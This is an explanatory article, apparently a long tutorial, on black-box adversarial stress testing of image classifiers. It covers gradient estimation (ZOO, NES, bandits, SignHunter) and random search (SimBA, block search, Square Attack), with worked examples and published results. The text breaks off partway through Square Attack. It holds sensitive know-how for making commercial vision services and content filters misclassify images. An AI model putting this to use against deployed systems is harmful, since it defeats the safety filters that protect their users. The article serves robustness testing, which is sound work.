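# Black-box adversarial stress testing of image classifiers without gradient access

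## What a black-box stress test measures and what the tester can see

A black-box adversarial stress test searches for images that an image classifier gets wrong. The tester submits an image, reads the output, changes the image slightly and submits it again, until the classifier makes an error or the tester reaches the submission limit. Each submission and its output count as one query. The tester can't see the weights, which are the model's learned numbers, and so can't compute gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in each pixel affects the output. Researchers call this black-box access. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can compute gradients directly. Most of the search methods come from security research, so researchers use the terms "attack" and "adversary", but developers run the same algorithms when they check a classifier before release.

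### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to between 0 and 1. The network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written z in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The label is the class with the highest number.

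Suppose the logits for a photograph of a cat are 3 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for bus. Softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the label is "cat". The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, though people treat these outputs as probabilities or confidence scores.

The most useful single number for a stress test is the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. For the cat, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 in logits. A tester who receives only probabilities can get the same number by subtracting the logarithms of the two classes' probabilities.

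### How large a change the test allows

An adversarial example is an image changed so that a classifier gets it wrong even though its true label stays the same. No program can verify that the true label is unchanged, so tests cap the size of the change and assume that a change that small preserves the label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, that the work they reviewed makes this assumption implicitly. The cap is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, and it requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the change.

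Three norms dominate. Take a change that moves four colour values by 4, −3, 0 and 0 steps out of 255.

- The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. (Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so that altering the red and the blue of one pixel counts once.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5 steps, or about 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 4 steps or about 0.016.

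A budget of ε = 4/255 in L-infinity lets every colour value in the image move by up to 4 steps in either direction, with no limit on how many of them move. An input to Inception-v3, a classifier common in this literature, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values. If all of them move by 4 steps, the L-infinity size is still 0.016 but the L2 size is about 8.1, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm. None of the norms matches human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

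The tester also chooses a goal. In an untargeted search any wrong class counts as a success, while a targeted search succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong class, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted errors are harder to produce, and the difficulty depends on the class chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. An untargeted search suits a general check of reliability, but a targeted one makes sense where one specific confusion would do most of the damage.

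### The search as an optimisation problem

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against such searches, gives the standard formulation for a tester who receives scores. Start from an image x that the classifier gets right, and fix a perturbation budget ε and a query budget n, the largest number of queries the search may spend on that image. Then

minimise m(x + d) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, using at most n queries,

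where m is the margin and the changed image must stay within the valid range of pixel values. The search succeeds as soon as it finds a negative margin, so it has no need of the true minimum. It fails when the queries run out. One step of a search can cost several queries, and a budget of 1,000 queries may buy far fewer than 1,000 steps.

Some tests instead require an error and minimise the size of the change. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, scored attacks this way, using the median squared L2 distance between the original and altered images. This measures how close the nearest known error is to the original image. Fixed-budget tests measure how often an error is found within a distance chosen in advance, and they produce the success rates below.

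Two pixels are enough to see the difficulty. Take a classifier that sorts grey two-pixel images into two classes, and an image whose pixels both start at 0.5. Write d₁ and d₂ for the changes to the pixels, and let the margin be

m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂.

With no change, the margin is 0.5 and the classifier is right. Under an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.2, each pixel can change by up to 0.2 in either direction. Darkening only the first pixel by 0.2 lowers the margin to 0.1, and brightening only the second by 0.2 lowers it to 0.3. The classifier makes an error only when both changes are made together, which brings the margin to 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1. A tester with white-box access can find this combination from the gradient, (2, −1), by moving each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its component. A black-box tester has to find it by querying the classifier.

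How hard that is depends on the output. If the margin is a difference between two logits, the classifier returns the following.

| Change (d₁, d₂) | Margin | Probability of the true class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | right |
| (0, +0.2) | 0.3 | 0.57 | right |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.52 | right |
| (−0.2, +0.2) | −0.1 | 0.48 | wrong |

A tester who sees probabilities learns from the second and third queries that both moves lower the margin and that the first pixel matters more. With only labels, the tester gets the same answer three times and learns nothing about direction until the error appears. Whether an adversarial example exists also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget of 0.2, the lowest reachable margin is 0.5 − 0.2√5, about 0.05, which is still positive, so there is no adversarial example.

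### Success rates, and what a failed search proves

Two figures summarise a test over many images. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct images for which the search finds an error within its budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so it also reflects mistakes the classifier made before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the search finds errors for 360 of those 900. The attack success rate is 40%, and robust accuracy is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. If a weaker classifier labelled only 600 of the images correctly before the attack, the same 40% success rate would give a robust accuracy of 36%.

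If the search finds an adversarial example, and a person agrees that the true label still holds, the classifier is not robust on that image. Anyone can confirm this by submitting the example again. A failed search shows only that the classifier was right on the particular images the search tried. In the two-pixel case, the errors fill one sixty-fourth of the permitted square, so a tester who tries 20 random points inside it will miss them about 73% of the time and might mistakenly report the image as robust.

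An attack can miss errors that exist, so it gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with a mathematical proof that no error exists within the budget, which gives a lower bound but is much harder to obtain. Their case study shows how loose the upper bound can be. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks with white-box access and, against the same defence, found adversarial examples for 100% of the images. Brendel and colleagues blame weak attacks for a run of premature claims of robustness in those years.

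### Levels of access

The term "black-box" covers a wide range of situations. Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks, 102 of them from major security and machine learning conferences, and sorted them along four axes.

The first axis is whether the tester can query the classifier interactively before submitting a final image. If not, the tester has to build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they also fool the classifier. The second axis is the detail of the output: the predicted label alone, the scores of the top k classes, or the scores of all classes. Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that use only the label are called label-only, though many papers call them decision-based or hard-label. The last two axes are the quality and quantity of the data the tester starts with. Quality depends on how much the data overlaps with the classifier's training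 data (not at all, partly or completely), and quantity counts as sufficient if the tester could train a useful model on the data.

Commercial services have offered every level of output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) reported that a Clarifai service for detecting indecent images returned the full probability, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and Google Photos returned labels without scores. They also noted that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 at the time, so a search of a million queries cost about $2,400.

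The number of queries an attack needs differs greatly between the levels of access. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports dozens of queries per adversarial example for the best score-based attacks and thousands for label-only attacks, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks. These figures are rules of thumb from papers about defences, and the actual number depends on the perturbation budget, the goal and the classifier, but the ordering matches the two-pixel example. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also describes score-based attacks as generally the stronger kind.

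Attacks that see more of the model's output have not always performed better, though, because research has concentrated on a few settings. Of the 24 combinations in Suya and colleagues' table, 12 had no published attack. For access to top-k scores, which they consider the most likely case for a deployed service, they found only one attack designed for it. They adapted a strong score-based method to this setting and tested it on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top class's score visible. The adapted method clearly beat the existing top-k attack, but SignFlip, a label-only method that ignores the score, beat the adapted method over most of the query range. A tester who receives one or a few scores should probably run a label-only search too.

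A tester's access can also fall between black-box and white-box. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls everything in between "gray-box", such as when a tester knows the architecture but not the weights. Someone who tests a classifier through an interface and knows which public model its makers started from also has gray-box access.

### Classifiers made by fine-tuning

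Few organisations now train an image classifier from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they take a model that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images and continue training it on their own, smaller task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the pretrained model. Linear probing freezes the model and trains only a new final layer, which maps the model's internal features to the new classes. Other methods fall between these two and update few parameters. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2%. With all of these methods, the finished classifier keeps much of the pretrained model, which may be public. Suya and colleagues treat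 access to a pretrained model as a separate resource, because a tester who has no data still benefits from whatever the pretrained model has in common with the target.

### Reasons for testing without gradients

The most obvious reason to test a classifier without gradients is that its owner provides access only through an interface and does not release the weights. An outside auditor, or a company that buys the classifier as a service, can test it only through that interface.

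A second reason, which applies even to a tester who owns the whole system, is that parts of the system may not be differentiable. For example, a preprocessing step that rounds pixel values has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient computed through it carries no information. Suya and colleagues observe that searches that never estimate a gradient can handle such models, whereas it makes little sense to estimate a gradient that does not exist.

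A classifier can also have gradients that are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist, which is called gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues argue that searches using only the model's predicted label have the best chance of getting past it.

A black-box test does not replace a white-box test, and a tester who has working gradients but doesn't use them is ignoring available information. According to NIST, the main reason for analysing white-box attacks is to test how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

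### Origins

NIST traces attacks of this general kind to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, one of them for deep image classifiers, and both needed white-box access. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that requirement. They queried a remote classifier for labels, trained a substitute model on those labels, and attacked the substitute, expecting the same images to fool the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, needed no substitute because they estimated gradients from confidence scores. Later that year, Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which needed only the predicted label and worked on classifiers of full-sized photographs.

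## Estimating the gradient from changes in the scores

A tester who receives scores can measure the gradient instead of computing it. In the two-pixel example, comparing the margins of slightly altered copies of the image recovers the gradient, (2, −1). *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* lists gradient estimation as one of two common approaches to score-based attacks. The other is random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that help.

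### One colour value at a time

Write m(x) for the margin of image x, and eᵢ for a change that raises colour value i by 1 and leaves the rest alone. For a small number h, the central difference

ĝᵢ = [m(x + h·eᵢ) − m(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

approximates the derivative of the margin with respect to that colour value. A Taylor expansion gives the size of the error. Raising the value by h changes the margin by h·m′ + h²·m″/2 + h³·m‴/6 and smaller terms, and lowering it by h gives the same terms with the odd ones reversed in sign. Subtraction cancels the h² terms, and division by 2h leaves m′ + h²·m‴/6. Halving h therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. For the function t³ at t = 1, where the true slope is 3, the formula gives exactly 3 + h².

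On the toy classifier, with m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂ and h = 0.01, the four queries return margins of 0.52 and 0.48 for the first pixel and 0.49 and 0.51 for the second. The estimates are 0.04/0.02 = 2 and −0.02/0.02 = −1, which are exact because this margin is linear. Moving each pixel by ε = 0.2 against the sign of its estimate gives the change (−0.2, +0.2), which takes the margin from 0.5 to −0.1. A fifth query confirms that the classifier now mislabels the image.

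The problem is the number of queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, at two queries per value. A search may need hundreds of steps, and a hundred steps would take about 30 million queries for one image. The one-sided formula [m(x + h·eᵢ) − m(x)]/h reuses the query for the unchanged image, so it needs only 150,529 queries per gradient, but its error shrinks in proportion to h instead of h².

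ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses the central difference with h = 0.0001. At each iteration it picks 128 colour values, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for those values, and updates only them. It minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant times the margin, with the margin cut off at zero. It therefore searches for a small change that causes an error, without a fixed perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues calculate the margin from the log probabilities because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability.

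For large images, ZOO also searches a smaller space by adjusting a 32 × 32 × 3 grid (3,072 values) and stretching it to the full size of the image. If progress stalls, it can switch to a finer grid and concentrate on the regions that have changed most.

On two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, ZOO found untargeted errors for every image tested, as did the white-box attack it imitates. On Inception-v3, it succeeded for 88.9% of 150 photographs, with a limit of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image. The average L2 change was 1.20, against 0.37 for the white-box attack. In a deliberately hard case, Chen and colleagues made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the switch to finer grids.

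### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues applied natural evolution strategies (NES), a method from derivative-free optimisation, to this problem. NES changes every colour value at once.

1. Draw a random direction u, with one number per colour value from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Query the pair x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small smoothing width.
3. Divide the difference between the two margins by 2σ. The result approximates the slope of the margin along u.
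4. Multiply u by that slope, repeat for k directions, and average:

   ĝ = (1/k) Σⱼ {[m(x + σuⱼ) − m(x − σuⱼ)] / 2σ} uⱼ

5. Move every colour value by a fixed step η against the sign of its estimate, then clip any value that has left the perturbation budget or the valid pixel range.

The average approximates the true gradient g because the slope along u is approximately the dot product g·u. Component i of (g·u)u is gᵢuᵢ² plus the terms gⱼuⱼuᵢ for every j ≠ i. On average, uᵢ² is 1 and uⱼuᵢ is 0, which leaves gᵢ.

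Suppose the first draw for the toy classifier is u = (1, 0.5). The slope is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the estimate is (1.5, 0.75). The second component has the wrong sign, so a full step of 0.2 would lower both pixels and leave the margin at 0.3. A second draw, (0.4, −1.2), has a slope of 2 and contributes (0.8, −2.4). The average of the two estimates, (1.15, −0.825), has the right signs, and a full step based on it causes a misclassification.

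Pairing each query with its mirrored query cancels a large noise term. An estimate built from single queries, m(x + σu)u/σ, also has the right average, but with a margin of 0.5 and σ = 0.001 it contains the term 500u, which is pure noise. In the earlier preprint *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) rewrote the paired formula as finite differences along random directions, so NES and ZOO differ mainly in the directions they probe.

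The ImageNet experiments used σ = 0.001 and 50 queries, or 25 pairs, to estimate each gradient of 268,203 components. If all the components had the same size, an estimate would get only about 50.4% of the signs right. That is enough because the search takes hundreds of steps and the small advantage accumulates.

One step can also succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20% of the gradient's signs their true values and set the rest at random, so about 60% were correct. A single step of 0.05 then fooled the Inception-v3 classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the large photo collection it was trained on.

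### Bias, variance and the choice of settings

The estimate has two kinds of error. Bias is the gap between its average and the true gradient, and variance is its scatter around that average.

Bias comes from the smoothing width. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) explains that the method estimates the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of the original over a cloud of random points around x. Blurring leaves a linear margin unchanged, so it adds no bias, but if the margin curves within the cloud, the blurred and original gradients can differ. Sampling more directions does not reduce this bias. *ENGINE* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models with such estimates, proves that the expected value of the estimate equals the blurred gradient, up to a fixed scaling matrix, however many directions the method samples.

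*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that the squared bias of the one-sided version is at most (σ²/4)·L²·(d + 3)³, where d is the number of colour values and L limits how fast the gradient can change. Halving σ cuts this worst-case bound to a quarter. The bound is of little use for predicting the bias on an actual image, because with d = 268,203 and σ = 0.001, the factor in front of L² is nearly 5 billion.

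The estimate varies because the directions are random. For a linear margin, the estimate of component i from one pair has variance ‖g‖² + gᵢ², where ‖g‖ is the L2 length of the gradient. In the toy case these variances are 9 and 6, so the standard deviations are 3 and about 2.4, larger than the components themselves. Averaging over k directions divides the variance by k, so 100 pairs reduce the standard deviations to 0.3 and 0.24.

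The variance summed over all components is (d + 1)‖g‖²/k. A tester would need about d pairs, or 2d queries, to make the typical error as small as the gradient, and the full central difference uses the same number. Random directions therefore save queries only because the search can work with a bad estimate.

A tester with a fixed query budget has to trade the accuracy of each gradient estimate against the number of steps. With 10,000 queries, using 50 per estimate allows 200 steps, while using 500 allows 20.

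Choosing the smoothing width σ involves another compromise. Any error in the returned scores is divided by 2σ, so a very small width magnifies it. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) derives an error bound in which the noise term grows as the width shrinks and the bias term grows as it widens. The best width depends on the classifier, so testers tune it by trial.

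### What NES found in 2017 and 2018

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs and a random target class for each, under an L-infinity budget of 0.05. In the 2018 paper, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. The 2017 preprint gives the same success rate with a mean of 24,780, so a minority of difficult images used a large share of the queries. On CIFAR-10 the mean was 4,910. The experiments allowed up to a million queries per image, and the same algorithm would have had a much lower success rate with a limit of 10,000.

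The search took far more queries when the changes had to still produce the target label after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. In the preprint's test on ten images, it used an average of 3.78 million queries per image, with the larger perturbation budget of 0.1.

In their demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, Ilyas and colleagues could see scores only for the top labels, and these were neither probabilities nor logits. The labels for a photograph of skiers did not include "dog", so there was no "dog" score to raise. They therefore started from a photograph of a dog. They moved it as close to the skiing photograph as they could while "dog" stayed on the list, used estimated gradients to raise the "dog" score, and repeated both steps. The final image looked like the skiers and was within 0.1 of the skiing photograph in L-infinity distance, but the service labelled it "dog"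 with a score of 91%.

The same procedure succeeded on 93.6% of images against Inception-v3 when only the top class's score was visible, with a median of 49,624 queries. The preprint also describes an untargeted test on Google's service, where the search lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels for a photograph of a rifle. These demonstrations used single photographs, so they can't be used to estimate the service's error rate, even at the time.

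### Using what is already known about gradients

NES uses no prior knowledge of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with far fewer queries than colour values, it is nearly equivalent to least squares, which is optimal when nothing is known in advance. But a tester does know something about the gradients of image classifiers, and the bandit method uses two known regularities, called priors.

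Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over square tiles preserves much of its direction. The search can then estimate one number per tile and colour channel. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, a 224 by 224 colour image has 2,352 unknowns instead of 150,528. ZOO's coarse grid also relies on the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

Gradients at successive steps are also similar. In an NES search on ImageNet photographs, the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was typically about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. NES nevertheless estimates the gradient from scratch at each step.

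The bandit method keeps a running guess v at the direction that will cause an error. ("Bandit" refers to problems where a player learns only the result of the action taken.) Each round, it draws a random direction u and uses two queries to test copies of the image, one moved slightly along v + δu and the other along v − δu, where δ is a small number. It then shifts v towards whichever direction lowers the margin more, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two margins, and moves the image along v. The guess starts out poor and improves as the image moves.

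Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods by running untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and at most 10,000 queries per image. The results under the L-infinity budget follow.

| Method | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
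| Bandit, previous steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The mean number of queries covers only successful attacks, so it can mislead. In the middle row, carrying information between steps halved the failure rate, but the mean rose slightly because it now included harder images that NES had failed on. On the images that NES had solved, the mean fell by 30%. Under an L2 budget, all three methods failed more often, and the full bandit method still failed on 15.5% of the images.

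### Estimating only the signs

A step under an L-infinity budget uses the sign of each gradient component and ignores its size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) built SignHunter around this fact in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. It starts from a guess at all the signs, flips every one, and keeps the flip if the scores move in the desired direction. It then repeats this for the first half of the colour values, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values.

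On the toy classifier, changing the two pixels by (+0.2, +0.2) gives a margin of 0.7. Flipping both signs lowers the margin to 0.3, so the search keeps the flip. Flipping the first pixel's sign back raises the margin to 1.1, so the search undoes it. Flipping the second pixel's sign back instead lowers the margin to −0.1, so the classifier makes an error on the fourth query.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete pass does at least as well as a single white-box step along the true signs, if small differences in the scores accurately reflect the slope. For an Inception-v3 image, this guarantee requires about a million queries, but the search usually succeeds with far fewer. With a limit of 10,000 queries, averaged over three image collections and two norms, they report 3.8 times fewer failures and 2.5 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks combined. Part of the explanation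 is that an attack can succeed with only a minority of the signs correct. Getting the 30% with the largest gradients right was enough to fool the classifiers on about 70% of images. SignHunter also has no smoothing width or step size to tune.

These methods remain in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts NES, the bandit method, SignHunter and three other score-based attacks as components of a newer method.

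### Where the estimate breaks down

Finite differences work only if a small change in the image produces a measurable change in the scores, and several common features of deployed classifiers prevent this.

The change may never reach the model if a service accepts only files with whole-number colour values, because the smallest possible change is then 1/255, or about 0.004. Rounding the values to save the file would erase ZOO's change of h = 0.0001. With NES at σ = 0.001, it would return about 95% of the colour values to what they were.

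Rounding the scores can also hide the change produced by a small h. Suppose the toy classifier returns probabilities to two decimals. With h = 0.0001, every query returns 0.62, so the estimated gradient is (0, 0). With h = 0.05, the rounded probabilities give about (2.1, −0.85), which has the right signs. On a classifier with more curvature, though, the larger h would also add bias.

Saturation is harder to repair. Inception-v3 gave the bagel photograph a probability of 97.0% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". A service that rounds to two decimals would report the second probability as zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so taking logarithms helps only if the service returns enough digits. Noise that a defence deliberately adds to the scores, as in *Random Logit Scaling*, also hides small differences.

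Some classifiers have scores that stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump. A decision tree, for example, compares input values with thresholds and returns the same score for every input that gives the same results. If the threshold is 0.4 and the value is 0.5, changing the value by 0.01 doesn't change the score, so the estimated gradient is zero, although lowering the value by 0.11 might flip the prediction.

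In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Rajhans and Khawarev measured how badly this can mislead a tester. They used tables of security data, not images, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of data. One classifier, trained to recognise phishing sites from 48 features of their web addresses and pages, was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack as the L-infinity budget rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

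The index was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.981 without any attack. It was 0.362 under Square Attack, a random search that uses scores without estimating a gradient, and 0.653 under HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. HopSkipJump therefore found far more errors than ZOO, despite having less information.

ZOO had the larger query budget on this dataset, at about 980 queries per input for each perturbation budget, against 150 for Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev also gave ZOO up to ten times as many steps, and the index did not change. They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the flat surface. But the extra queries did not widen the spacing between the probed points, so their tests leave open whether wider spacing would have crossed some of the jumps. The gap was stable across five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of four datasets, with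 a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

A random forest averages its trees, so its output is smoother and gave ZOO more changes in the scores from which to estimate a gradient. The forest's index on the phishing data was 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack, and extra queries made ZOO stronger.

Most image classifiers are neural networks and have no such flat regions of their own, but heavy rounding of the input creates them, as would boosted trees trained on a pretrained network's features. A tester can check for the problem by counting how many paired queries return identical scores. If most do, the estimated gradient contains little information, and a failed search is almost no evidence of robustness.

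## Searching with scores by trial and error

A tester can also use the scores without estimating a gradient. In random search, the tester tries a change to the image, queries the classifier once, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The tester repeats this from the best image so far until the margin is negative or the queries run out. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, trace the idea to work by Rastrigin in 1963. Random search only compares two margins to see which is lower, so it can make large changes where finite differences need tiny ones. That probably explains why Square Attack found errors on the boosted trees that ZOO missed.

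Random search methods differ mainly in the changes they propose. On the toy classifier, where m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂ and each pixel can move by up to 0.2, the four corners of the permitted square have these margins:

| Corner (d₁, d₂) | Margin |
|---|---|
| (+0.2, +0.2) | 0.7 |
| (+0.2, −0.2) | 1.1 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.3 |
| (−0.2, +0.2) | −0.1 |

With a linear margin, each pixel contributes separately, so the margin is lowest at the corner of the square where every pixel is pushed as far as the budget allows in the direction that lowers it. A randomly chosen corner causes an error one time in four, compared with one time in 64 for a random point in the square.

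The margins of real classifiers curve, so the lowest point need not be a corner. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, checked this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps and clips the result to the perturbation budget. When they ran it to convergence on CIFAR-10 images, most colour values ended at one limit of the budget or the other. The tester can therefore search only the corners, choosing a sign for each colour value, but an image with 268,203 values has 2 to the power of 268,203 corners, far too many to try.

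### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search called SimBA that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It needs a step size s and a set of orthonormal directions, which are patterns of change at right angles to one another, each with an L2 length of 1.

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Query the current image with s·q added. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
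3. Otherwise, query the image with s·q subtracted, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither version helps, discard q. Continue with a new direction until the label changes or the queries run out.

On the toy classifier with s = 0.2 and one pixel per direction, the search might start with the first pixel. Brightening it raises the margin to 0.9 and darkening it lowers the margin to 0.1, so the search keeps the darker pixel. Brightening the second pixel then causes an error. This takes three queries after the one for the original image.

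Because the directions are at right angles, T kept steps of size s produce a total change with an L2 norm of s√T. For example, 400 kept steps of size 0.2 produce a change with a norm of 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many kept steps within the same L2 limit.

The simplest directions change a single colour value. Guo and colleagues also used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and started with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies. These broad, smooth patterns were more useful on average. On a ResNet-50 classifier, adding or subtracting the change lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions but only 73% of the single colour values.

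Guo and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, with s = 0.2.

| Search | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour values | Untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| Low frequencies | Untargeted | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| Single colour values | Targeted | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
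| Low frequencies | Targeted | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

In the targeted test, the low-frequency version had a lower median query count but a higher mean, because it was faster on a typical image but very slow on a few. After 60,000 queries, it still had not produced the targeted error on about 2.5% of the images. Restricting the directions can exclude the changes that would cause the error. On CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide, the low-frequency version averaged 353 queries, compared with 322 for single colour values.

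SimBA was also tested on Google Cloud Vision with 50 photographs. Within 5,000 queries, it eliminated all three of the original top labels for about 70% of them.

None of these tests set a fixed perturbation budget, so the attack could change a difficult image more than the average one. With an L2 budget of 5 and at most 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the low-frequency version of SimBA failed on 12.7% of images against a ResNet-50 and 35.5% against Inception-v3. They point out that SimBA takes small steps and can't undo a bad one, because no later direction overlaps with that step's direction.

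### Choosing signs block by block

Moon and colleagues search the corners directly. They represent each corner by the set of colour values raised by ε, with all the others lowered by ε. On the toy classifier, the empty set darkens both pixels and gives a margin of 0.3. Adding only the first pixel to the set raises the margin to 1.1, while adding only the second lowers it to −0.1.

To save queries, the search begins with large blocks. For ImageNet it uses a 256 by 256 grid, later resized to fit the image, and divides it into blocks of 32 by 32. With three colour channels, this leaves 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 signs to choose. The search measures how much each block would help if raised, adds the most helpful ones to the set, and then checks whether removing any of them helps. After each pass it splits every block into four and repeats. Most of the searches ended before they reached the finest blocks.

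Each addition can change how helpful the remaining blocks are, and remeasuring them all would take one query per block. The search therefore ranks the remaining blocks by their old measurements and remeasures only the top one. If its new measurement is still better than the second block's old one, the search adds it without remeasuring the rest.

This shortcut is safe if blocks never become more helpful as the set grows, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that classifiers can violate it. Their search maximises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. In the example, raising the second pixel increases the loss by 0.57 if the first pixel is low and by 1.43 if it is high. An old measurement can therefore be too low, and the search may pass over a useful block.

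The method still did better than gradient estimation. Moon and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The success rates under three L-infinity budgets were as follows.

| Budget | NES | Bandit method | Block search | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48.2% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.03 | 74.8% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
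| 0.05 | 80.3% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Successful block searches took a mean of 722 queries (median 237) at the largest budget and 2,141 (median 1,249) at the smallest. In the first row, PGD's results show that adversarial examples existed for at least 99.5% of the images, so the block search missed nearly a fifth of the errors. A tester with only black-box access could not have known this.

They also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, which makes errors harder to find. With a budget of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries, the block search succeeded on 48.0% of 1,000 images, against 38.6% for the bandit method and 29.5% for NES. PGD reached 47.2%, but with only 20 steps, so this does not show that the block search is generally as strong as a white-box attack.

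### Square Attack

Square Attack drops the fixed grid and lets the changed region fall anywhere in the image. The L-infinity version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random. This is the first query.
2. Look up the current side length h in a schedule, and choose a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
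3. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random, and add either +2ε or −2ε to every value of that channel inside the square.
4. Clip the result to the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Query the new image. Keep it if the margin is lower than the best so far, and stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise return to step 2.

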